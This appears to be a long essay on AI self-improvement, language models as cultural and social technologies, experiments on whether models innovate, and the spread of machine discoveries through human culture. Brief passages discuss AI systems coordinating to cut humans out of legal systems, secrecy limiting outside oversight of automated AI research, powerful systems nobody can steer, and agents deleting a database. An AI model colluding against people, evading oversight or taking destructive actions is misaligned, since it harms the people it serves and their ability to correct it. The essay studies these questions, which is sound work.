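One likely reason is the training method. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is easy when a computer can check a proof or run a program. It is much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was good. AlphaGo Zero had ideal conditions for this method because the outcome of a Go game is easy to check, and the recent results suggest that AI's rate of improvement at a task depends heavily on how easily success can be checked. Christiano's argument may therefore not cover research judgement. If developers found an easy way to reward it, progress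 could speed up again.

### The company as the thing that improves

The evidence counts against several of Chollet's claims. He wrote that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, yet adding artificial labour seems to have sped up the work considerably. He also expected friction to keep the progress of self-improving systems roughly steady, but progress on Anthropic's index has sped up. A year of acceleration could still be the start of a curve that later flattens, as he said such curves tend to do. Chiang's contrast between civilisations and individuals looks less useful than it did in 2021, because models now do a growing part of the work through which civilisation improves its tools.

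Other parts of the collective argument still hold. No model has rebuilt itself alone. Anthropic's models improve inside a company with a large staff, enormous amounts of data, and computers that the company could not have made itself. People there still choose most of the research directions, and the AI's weak results on judgement suggest that their choices matter. Hanson's picture of thousands of small insights also seems to describe the work fairly, except that AI systems now supply many of them.

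But Hanson was thinking of insights that spread through a whole economy, whereas an AI company can keep many of its own secret. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company that kept its discoveries secret while its models did more and more of the research would have some of the enormous internal advantage that Hanson thought unlikely. It would still be a collective, though much smaller than civilisation. So far, leaks and competition have kept several companies fairly close together.

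Secrecy also affects how much warning other people get. When Yudkowsky said in 2008 that an intelligence explosion might take two years, Hanson replied that the world might notice after the first year and have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long. METR was able to assess the risks from Anthropic's models because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public read this assessment almost four months after that date.

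Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people would be safe if no single project pulled ahead. Yudkowsky feared even an intelligence explosion spread across many AIs, because he thought they could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. Hanson expected the AIs to keep respecting human property, since attacking it would weaken the laws that protected them from one another. History gives his view only limited support, because many societies have upheld property rights among their own members while taking land from people they excluded.

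## Language models as cultural and social technologies, from 2021

Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that advanced AI systems would be agents, which would either respect human property or take it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is a mistake to picture language models this way. In 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, and people were soon arguing about whether such systems were intelligent. In a *Wall Street Journal* column of July 2022, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Gopnik answered that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories". She called the models cultural technologies, meaning techniques for passing information from some people to others, as writing, print, libraries and search engines are.

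In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Shalizi (2025) calls a technology cultural only if it changes how people learn from one another. He narrows the term because all technologies are cultural in the loose sense that people learn them from others. Printing fits his definition because it changes how farmers hear about ploughs, but a better plough does not, even though it spreads from farmer to farmer.

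Cumulative culture requires people to invent improvements as well as pass on what they know. *Large Language Models as Cultural Technologies* (Gopnik, 2023) attributes these improvements to exploration, innovation and learning about causes, which Gopnik studies in young children.

### The golem and the soup

Gopnik (2024) later explained her view by contrasting two folk tales in *The Golem vs. Stone Soup*. In the first, someone brings a clay figure, the golem, to life and then can't control it. She thinks most talk of superintelligence retells this story. In the second, travellers tell some villagers that they can make soup from stones. The villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken, and the soup is excellent. According to the John Templeton Foundation's account of one of her talks, the learning algorithm is like the stones, and the flavour comes from millions of people who wrote the text,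 labelled the data and rated the answers.

The soup story is right about where a model's abilities come from. That is a claim about what the model is made of, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the golem story, which is about what a thing made only of clay does.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), Gopnik points out that a kitten is an intelligent agent and that one more kitten probably won't change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. If she is right, a technology can have enormous effects without being an agent, so her view does not imply that language models are unimportant.

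### From library catalogues to markets

Gopnik, Shalizi, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist James Evans gave the thesis its fullest form in *Science* in March 2025. The argument of Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, runs roughly like this:

1. A large language model is a compressed summary of an enormous amount of text that people wrote.
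2. The summary lets its users draw on what those people knew. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, at a distance, with thousands of earlier applicants.
3. People already rely on other summaries of what many people know or do. Library catalogues, prices, election results and economic statistics are examples.
4. Markets and bureaucracies also reorganise the information they summarise, so that millions of strangers can coordinate. Large models reorganise text and pictures in a comparable way.
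5. So the right comparisons for a large model are print, markets and bureaucracies, and not an intelligent agent.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used prices as his example. A baker who sees the price of flour rise knows to use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a rail strike. The price leaves out nearly everything about how flour reaches the shop, which makes it useful and sometimes dangerous. Farrell and his co-authors mention the central banks that relied on a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market.

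Shalizi explains that compression in step 1 involves treating different-looking passages as similar, which the model has to do because few prompts exactly match anything in the training text. This lets the model respond sensibly to new questions, but it also means the model ignores some distinctions, and nobody chose which ones.

People can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. Farrell and colleagues concede that there is "no reason, in principle, why an artificial system could not do so", but add that existing systems were still very far from it. They also concede that thinking of models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact", because earlier technologies such as print, markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They expect power to move towards those who can make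 full use of the models, and away from the people who supply the data.

Some people at Gopnik's talk worried that she was underestimating the risks. She told the John Templeton Foundation that the golem story distracts from the real ones, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and that anyone opening a hot-dog stand has to satisfy many regulations. Her position gives people less reason to fear a machine with its own plans, but they can still fear what its owners will do with it.

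### What a summary throws away

Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, develops the comparison with markets and bureaucracies. It begins from Herbert Simon's account of organisations, in which, because individual rationality is bounded, people build institutions that direct their attention and divide up the work. Simon calls business organisations and markets "vast distributed computers" in a passage quoted in Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025).

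Simon had once built such a computer out of people. In January 1956, he and Allen Newell had written their theorem-proving program, but the electronic computer had not arrived. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one step of the program or held one item of its memory, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi retells the story to show how hard it can be to distinguish an organisation from an information-processing machine.

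Farrell and Shalizi call the summaries that such systems use coarse-grainings, meaning descriptions of something complex that keep some information and discard the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough agreement about who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. Human societies of millions need impersonal coarse-grainings, such as censuses and prices. Farrell and Shalizi suggest examining what information each one discards and how that loss affects the balance of power.

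Their best example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which they take from the historian William Cronon. Once the market had standard grades, buyers could trade grain without inspecting it. But farmers sold to the owners of grain elevators, the big storehouses, who were free to mix what they bought. Suppose, with invented figures, that first-grade wheat may contain up to 5% dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while anything dirtier sells for $0.80:

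| Transaction | Bushels | Dirt | Grade | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer sells to the elevator | 1,000 | 1% | First | $1,000 |
| Second farmer sells to the elevator | 1,000 | 8% | Second | $800 |
| Elevator sells the mixture | 2,000 | 4.5% | First | $2,000 |

The elevator owner makes $200 without improving any wheat. The first farmer gets nothing extra for grain far cleaner than the grade requires, and the second loses 20 cents a bushel on grain that the owner then sells at the full price. The profit comes from information that the grades discard, and the elevator owner is the one who can exploit it. Many farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked merely technical.

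Farmers could at least find out where the line between grades was. A language model also treats some cases as alike and others as different, but even its developers often can't say where the line is. A person who loses a benefit because of such a model may find it even harder than the farmers did to explain what went wrong.

### Replacing a bureaucracy with one system

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025) also start from Simon but reach a different conclusion. If bureaucracies exist because people can attend to only a few things at a time, a machine without that limit could do a bureaucracy's work by itself. They describe a "single, vast, AGI system" that could complete all the required tasks quickly and dispassionately. They accept that a state run this way might be harder to understand and leave its citizens less free.

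Farrell and Shalizi reply that much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. In the 1930s, the US agency that ran public works had to balance stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. An optimiser needs a number for how much one goal is worth relative to the other, and no calculation provides it. Officials at every level settle such conflicts by compromise, and often revise the goals in the process.

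This is a good argument against a perfect bureaucracy, but human officials don't have the missing number either. Simon thought they satisficed, and a machine could do the same. Farrell and Shalizi's stronger point is that there is no general way to measure whether a model has balanced such goals well, so developers can't easily train it to do better. That fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that depend on judgement.

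Unusual cases are another difficulty. An official who meets a case that the rules don't cover may learn something about the rules, while an automated system may put it into an existing category with great confidence. Farrell and Shalizi argue that this problem affects every statistical model, because training for good average performance sacrifices accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The trade-off is real, but its size matters, because officials also mishandle unusual cases and a good enough model might handle them better than a tired clerk does.

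People also change their behaviour once they know how a system judges them. China's leaders have promoted provincial officials partly on economic growth, so officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders used a language model to assess their subordinates, the subordinates would have good reason to tailor their reports to it. Predicting unrest with AI is also difficult for a dictatorship, because it suppresses open dissent and so loses much of the data that a model would need to learn from.

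Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to be useful to governments. Branches of the US armed forces use different words for the same things, and the Pentagon has a programme to standardise their terms. A language model could translate between the branches, although some differences in wording reflect real differences in how they work. It could also connect a paper file in a Nebraska field office with statistics gathered in Florida.

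Their own "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy equipped with language models will be harder to control than its critics fear and its supporters hope. This is reassuring if the worry is a ruler who wants perfect obedience, but less so for step 5 of the risk argument, because a powerful system that nobody can steer precisely is one way for people to lose control.

People can also give a machine a job it is unsuited for. One of the two writers asked someone close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026.

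### Whether a cultural technology can also be an agent

Step 5 is the weakest part of the *Science* argument, because a model that does the work of a catalogue or a market may also do other things. A company turns the knowledge of thousands of employees into budgets and prices, so it is a social technology by any of these definitions, but it also signs contracts, sues competitors and lobbies governments. Farrell and colleagues say that people treat such systems as agents because large systems are hard to think about, and they compare chatbots to Peter Rabbit. But people who expect a company to pursue profit are usually right, and knowing that the company has no mind does little to help a tenant it wants to evict.

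Shalizi replies that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denies that models have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. This may be true of a model that only writes, but when a computer carries out the text as commands, a model that imitates an agent can have the same effects as a real agent.

Shalizi's earlier work also makes the distinction less comforting. In a 2010 essay that Farrell quotes at length, Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as inhuman systems with an "implacable drive" to expand, and chose the word "drive" because "purpose" seemed too human. In 2023 he and Farrell compared them to shoggoths, monstrous servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters. On this account, a system can expand and harm people without intending anything. Step 4 of the risk argument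 would therefore be almost as strong if it referred to harmful tendencies instead of goals.

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald test Gopnik's thesis by examining where models' words get their meaning. If models are like libraries, their words should get their meaning from people, just as a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can get their meaning this way. A program that swaps names at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but gets all its meaning from human sentences.

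Invented names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the reaction against it. This is evidently Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the model can't have copied the reference. The simplest explanation is that it intended the name to stand for him. Some philosophers hold that a system has intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well, and on that view the example is evidence of a limited kind of agency. Defenders of the library view can reply that the reader, not the model, connects the name to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising reply but doubt that it works.

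### Training by reward and acting for hours

When the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Gopnik on Conversations with Tyler in October 2025, he complained that the *Science* article ignored reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and could already prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that people's reasoning is also a pattern in text, and that the models reproduce it. She said that the Berkeley library contains more knowledge than Cowen does, and that nobody takes the legal code for a lawyer even though it contains more law than any lawyer does.

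Her reply fits a model trained only to predict text. Reinforcement learning can also reward solutions unlike anything a person has written, and it lets a model learn from its failed attempts, which a library cannot do. Shalizi partly concedes this in a note, saying that training can deliberately move a model away from the patterns in its source text and that the possibilities are huge. Such a model then starts from a summary of human writing, and only tests can show how far beyond it the model gets.

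The comparison with a library has also become less apt as language models have started to work as agents. A coding agent can spend hours writing a program, running it, reading the errors and trying something else. Gopnik told the John Templeton Foundation that she would change her mind if a system explored the external world by itself and revised its views accordingly. The coding agent does a limited version of this inside a computer, but it still falls short of the way her young son explored when he tried nearly everything one can do with a spoon and an avocado.

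Farrell and Shalizi offer a partial answer, citing research in which models tended to become less coherent, or "hot messes", the longer they reasoned. An incoherent agent is less likely to carry out a long plan against anyone, though it can still cause harm, for example by deleting a database. Evans, their co-author on the *Science* article, has since turned to societies of AI agents.

### The same inheritance

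Gopnik distinguishes models from minds partly by where their abilities come from. Lupyan and colleagues make that difference look smaller, because they think human intelligence also rests largely on the ready-made abstractions in language. For example, deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some nonverbal reasoning tests. In experiments, people also learn new categories more easily when the categories have names.

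Brain scans seem to show that language serves to communicate thoughts, not to produce them. Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues drew this conclusion after finding that the brain's language areas are not active when people do arithmetic or think about what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language may help to build an ability that later works without it. The scans can't rule this out, because they show which areas an adult uses, not how the adult acquired the skill.

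Shalizi would probably still insist on a distinction he borrows from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with her, while "intellect" is the stock of methods and symbols, such as the alphabet, that a community keeps. Shalizi says that language models provide intellect, not intelligence. But if Lupyan and colleagues are right, much of what looks like intelligence in a person is intellect she has absorbed, and a machine that has absorbed more of it could outperform her at many things. It might still be unable to add to the stock, as the inventors of the alphabet did.

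## Whether language models can add to what they inherit, from 2023

In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik at Berkeley had already tested whether language models can produce anything new. They distinguished imitation, which passes on what some people already know, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They predicted that models would imitate well and innovate poorly, because a model trained to predict text does well by matching what people wrote, whether or not it is true.

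They used "imitation" to include some generalisation as well as word-for-word copying. For example, someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can work out that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They accepted that models could do this, but doubted that models could go far beyond what people had already passed on.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

In one experiment, people had to do a job without the usual tool. For example, they had to draw a circle without a compass, and could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but the teapot has a round base to trace. In the other half of the experiment, people saw the same objects and chose the one that went best with a compass. Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models:

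| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would solve a third of the problems. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did far worse, presumably because it kept choosing the ruler, as Yiu and colleagues had predicted. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, solved 76%. The adults were clearly better than GPT-4, but the nine-point gap between GPT-4 and the children is less than twice its standard error, so this experiment alone can't establish that the children were better too.

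The other experiment used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, the blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes the machine needs a combination. Because the machine and the word are invented, nobody can solve the task from inherited knowledge. Four-year-olds played with the machine and worked out which blocks were blickets. Yiu and colleagues then described the children's tests in words to several models, including ChatGPT, and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The models failed to work out the rule. Some cited the team's own published articles on blickets as the source of their answers.

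According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu concluded at the time that models can summarise conventional wisdom but "cannot expand, create, change, abandon, evaluate, and improve on" it as a young human can. The blicket experiment only weakly supported such a broad conclusion, because the children chose their own tests while the models only read about them.

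### Newer models and the blicket machine

Yiu and Gopnik later helped to run a fairer version, which Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. One group of 102 adults tested four objects on a similar machine in any combination they liked. Another 102 watched a recording of someone else's tests, and a third group of 102 proposed their own tests but saw the results of another person's. When the machine needed all the right objects at once, 69% of those who ran their own tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of those who watched and 12% of those who saw results that didn't match their proposals. So people also do worse when they learn from someone else's experiments, which is how the models of 2023 had to learn.

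This time the models ran their own tests. The table counts an attempt as successful if it identified both the objects and the rule:

| | Machine needs all the right objects | One right object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults running their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
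| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 succeeded more often than the adults did. Samiei and colleagues define the top human performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have succeeded more often than they did. They write that even strong models generally remain below this group on the harder rule. The number of tests used in successful attempts is a better comparison. On the harder rule, the top performers needed 8.5 tests on average, GPT-5 10.4, and adults overall 11.2.

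The study didn't include children, who may be better than adults at this task. Adults tend to assume that one object is enough to activate the machine, while young children more readily accept that it needs a combination. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which language models had the same bias as adults. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models with less confirmation bias, which more readily look for evidence against their current guess, solved blicket tasks more often. These results show that a language model can discover a new causal rule by experiment, but they don't refute the original claim, which was about small children.

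### Newer models and unusual tools

Recent results on tools are less favourable to the models. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, gave ten models problems that require an unusual use of an ordinary object, such as using the hard, sharp tip of a key to open a sealed box. The models often picked a plausible object but named the wrong part of it or the wrong physical reason. Their scores fell by more than 60% when they had to get these details right. Strong logical reasoning didn't reliably help. However, Qian and colleagues built their answer key partly with a language model, so a model could lose marks for a workable solution that the key left out.

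Choosing among objects is also easier than noticing that a tool would help. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) studied this in *Lomekwi*, a game named after an early site of human tool use. A model has to open several locked doors within a limited number of actions. It can examine doors until it has found every key by luck, or it can combine the right two fragments into a machine that produces any key on demand. With ten doors, the slow method takes about 39 actions on average, and the model has 47. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the chance of winning into parts:

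chance of winning = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the model gathers the right fragments, R is the chance that it then builds the machine, E is the chance that it wins after building it, and G is the chance that it wins without building it. Larger models generally had higher C and E and won more often, but their R was lower. For example, Claude Opus built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku.

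Not building the machine is sometimes reasonable, because the slow method takes fewer actions on average in some versions of the game. Even so, the result suggests that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at noticing that an easier method exists. This matters in research, where nobody tells scientists when there is an easier method to find.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

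By the end of 2026, AI had solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades. One of them concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to be true, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the time needed in the worst case grows exponentially with n for any method.

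Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted the exponential time hypothesis with a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential in the number of variables. For example, if a method took 2^√n steps, going from 100 variables to 400 would raise the exponent only from 10 to 20. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly 10 million words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. According to the paper, OpenAI was claiming a similar result, which one of its internal models had found independently at about the same time.

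The Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem, dates from 1859 and sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any point can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says that is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

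Shalizi had written in 2025 that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things no individual mind could. If large models did too, he added, he had no idea what those achievements might be: "Maybe we'll find out." A proof of this length is a good candidate for such an achievement.

### Feedback that doesn't come from text

The view of models as imitators underrated what happens when a developer gives a model a way to check its answers. In mathematics it can work like this:

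1. The model writes many attempts at a proof.
2. A program such as Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results.
3. In training, the developer adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.
4. In use, the model keeps what passed, reads the errors in what failed, and tries again.

A calculation shows why the check matters. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, independently of the others. A model that makes 5,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, but without a check, someone who picked an attempt at random would be right only one time in 1,000. So even a model that mostly imitates can produce something new, provided that it varies its attempts and something reliable separates the good from the bad. Henrich's model of craftsmen has the same structure, since most learners do worse than the person they copied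 and progress depends on recognising the rare one who does better. My calculation leaves out the training step, which makes success more likely on each later attempt.

A proof checker can reject a paragraph that reads exactly like a mathematician's work, even though it doesn't test the argument against the physical world. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, contrasts this with asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. In 2023 Yiu and colleagues wrote that nothing in the training of language models was designed to seek the truth, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning might come closer, although the ones they tested on the blicket task did badly. Developers have since combined language-model training with reinforcement learning, so the autumn results count against Yiu and colleagues' description of language models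 more than against their theory of innovation.

### What the proofs inherited

Someone who sees models as cultural technologies can answer that people supplied nearly everything the models worked with. Riemann posed the problem, generations of mathematicians developed the theory around it, and programmers built Lean. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, including three on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that mathematicians discovered in the 1840s.

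All this is true, but it is equally true of human mathematicians. Newton also inherited earlier work, and nobody concludes that he added nothing to it. The reply still shows that these results are poor evidence of what an AI could achieve without human culture, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go from the rules alone.

The Riemann proof also raises the question of what counts as adding to culture. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can use the theorem but can't yet learn much from the proof. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue that technology is largely about doing well at a task, whereas science often seeks understanding. By that standard, the proof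 is so far an incomplete contribution to science. Anthropic published the 3-SAT result both in Lean and as a written paper, although the paper is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

### Whether recombining separates models from people

Henrich and Muthukrishna explain much of human invention as the recombination of existing ideas. Gutenberg's press, for example, combined type, ink and a wine press. These proofs may well be recombinations too, and Alpöge's own account is about making two ideas work together. A common objection to the claim that models innovate is that they only recombine ideas people already had. Anyone who accepts Henrich and Muthukrishna's explanation can't consistently make this objection and still count Gutenberg's press as an innovation.

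Yiu and colleagues instead distinguish interpolating within what people know from extrapolating beyond it. This distinction depends on how one measures distance. A teapot is far from a compass if distance is measured by how often the two words occur together, but close if it is measured by whether each can guide a pencil in a circle. A model that has learned the second measure could choose the teapot by interpolation. So could a person, so one can't tell from a correct answer whether either of them interpolated or extrapolated.

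Testing is a better dividing line between what language models can and cannot add. Most combinations of existing things are useless, so someone has to test them, as Gutenberg had to find out whether his ink would stick to metal. A model that only predicts text can propose combinations but has no independent way to learn which of them work. This limit matters most for what Derex calls new physical effects, because nobody can learn about an effect from text if no one has observed it. Neither the 3-SAT algorithm nor the Riemann proof required a new physical effect, so they are weak evidence of how well models would do at discovering one.

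People also decide which problems are worth solving. The 3-SAT question and the Riemann hypothesis were already famous, so the models' users knew where to look. When a mathematician defines a new kind of object or asks a question that opens a new field, Lean cannot show whether it was worth doing.

### Research without an answer key

Much research has no equivalent of Lean. METR found that models designed no useful evaluations of AI, which suggests that they are weaker at such work. This may be because they settle on an idea too soon. Qian and colleagues saw models commit early to wrong hypotheses about tools instead of exploring.

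Settling too soon is the kind of weakness Gopnik would expect. On Conversations with Tyler, she borrowed an idea from computer science, in which a "high-temperature" search tries wild ideas from across the range of possibilities and a "low-temperature" one makes small changes to what is already there. She thinks young children mostly do the first and scientists have to alternate between the two. Language models also have a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is, but Qian and colleagues found that raising it barely improved the models' answers. Wild ideas do little harm when a program can discard the bad ones. Without such a program, the model has to judge the ideas itself, and extra randomness doesn't help it do that. Gopnik was still arguing in July 2026, in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, that children have abilities AI lacks.

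She may be right about that, but the claim that language models only transmit what people know is now false. It is still plausible that predicting text gives a model access to what people know, but that reliably adding to this knowledge requires a way to test which new ideas are right. If so, models will add most where checks are quick and dependable, including in breaking into computers, where an attacker soon learns whether an attack has worked. Developers could extend this to more fields by connecting models to laboratories, where experiments can show that a plausible idea is wrong.

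## AI as a participant in cultural evolution, from 2022

A discovery becomes part of human culture only if people learn it and pass it on. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis hasn't become part of human culture, because mathematicians can't yet learn much from it. Since 2022, researchers have been testing which machine discoveries people keep, and what happens to human culture when machines retell it, recommend it and learn from one another.

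*Machine culture* (2023), by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues including Joseph Henrich and Maxime Derex, sets out a framework for this work. It treats culture as something that evolves, which requires variation (people know and do different things), transmission (they learn from one another) and selection (some of what they know spreads more than the rest). The paper argues that machines now take part in all three.

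Its example of variation comes from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone further from the edge than was traditionally recommended so early in a game. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

Chatbots take part in cultural transmission. People have used language models to help revive languages that are close to extinction. But many models reproduce the stereotype that nurses are women, so someone who asks a chatbot to improve a text may pass it on without noticing.

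The paper's example of selection is the "who to follow" suggestions on Twitter, now X, which brought the most new followers to users who were already the most popular. The software changed whom people learned from without writing anything itself. People also influence chatbots through selection, because developers train chatbots on people's choices between possible answers.

Older technologies also contributed to cultural transmission and selection. Printing transmitted ideas, and bestseller lists help select them, but a bestseller list is not usually considered a participant in culture. Variation is therefore stronger evidence of participation than transmission or selection, because printing presses did not produce ideas that their users lacked.

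### A strategy that people dropped

*Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment by the institute's own researchers as the first controlled experiment on people learning from AI. The experiment, reported in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), used a transmission chain, like the chains of students who improved the wheel. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this method to study how memories change in retelling (*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, 2026).

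Players saw a network of six nodes joined by arrows. Following an arrow won or lost them points, from a gain of 140 to a loss of 100, and they had 15 seconds to choose a path of eight moves. People tend to stop considering a path once they see a large loss on it, even if it leads to bigger gains. Before choosing, each player watched the previous player's path through the same network and saw its score.

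The 177 participants formed 1,600 chains of eight players. In half the chains, an algorithm took the second position. The researchers gave it the opposite bias to the human players, so it readily accepted early losses, but tuned it to be only about as good as a person overall. They didn't tell players whether the player they were watching was a human or a machine.

In half the networks, the human habit of avoiding losses lowered players' scores. In these networks, the player immediately after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players who had no algorithm before them. The next player's gain was about 13 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and later players gained nothing.

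People copied high-scoring paths more than low-scoring ones, but they copied the algorithm's paths less than human paths with the same score. They also copied human paths less when those paths included large losses. They couldn't know which paths came from the algorithm, so they seem to have been avoiding the losses.

### A strategy that people kept

The Max Planck group then designed a task in which a machine's discovery might last, described in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026). The task gave 1,155 people networks of 12 points, with ten moves in each. Players could see only the arrows leading from where they stood. A player who always took the best immediate reward could collect at most ten gains of 200, or 2,000 points, but one who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach a part of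 the network with rewards of 400 and finish with as many as 2,650.

A simple learning algorithm discovered this by playing 1,000 networks in about five minutes. People rarely did, and many never considered it. The preprint *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) quotes one player who wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

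The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | 2022 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1,600 chains of eight players | 30 populations, each with five generations of eight |
| Machines | One, in second place, in half the chains | Three of the eight players in the first generation, in half the populations |
| Machine's skill | About the same as a person's | Well above a typical person's |
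| Whom a learner could copy | Only the previous player | One of five players from the previous generation, with their average scores shown |
| What there was to learn | A path through one network | A rule that worked on new networks |
| Outcome | Benefit gone within two or three players | Strategy still in use at the end in 9 of 15 populations |

In the 15 populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from them. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it. About 90% of that generation chose to learn from a machine, though they knew only its score. After watching others play, about 40% of learners in the populations with machines could describe the strategy in their own words, compared with 2% in those without.

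"Still in use" is a fairly lenient standard, because Brinkmann and colleagues classified each generation by its best player. The average lead over human-only populations also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last. The strategy persisted after the machines were gone, but it was fading in some populations and had died out in six.

A strategy that would be lost in a chain can survive in a population because only one learner in each generation has to pick it up. Suppose anyone who watches the strategy has a 40% chance of learning it. In the 2022 experiment, six people came after the algorithm in each chain, so the chance that all six would learn the strategy in turn is 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%. If eight people all watch someone who uses it, the chance that at least one of them learns it is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, and the next generation can then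 copy that person. The real populations did worse than this, partly because each learner could choose from only five of the eight players.

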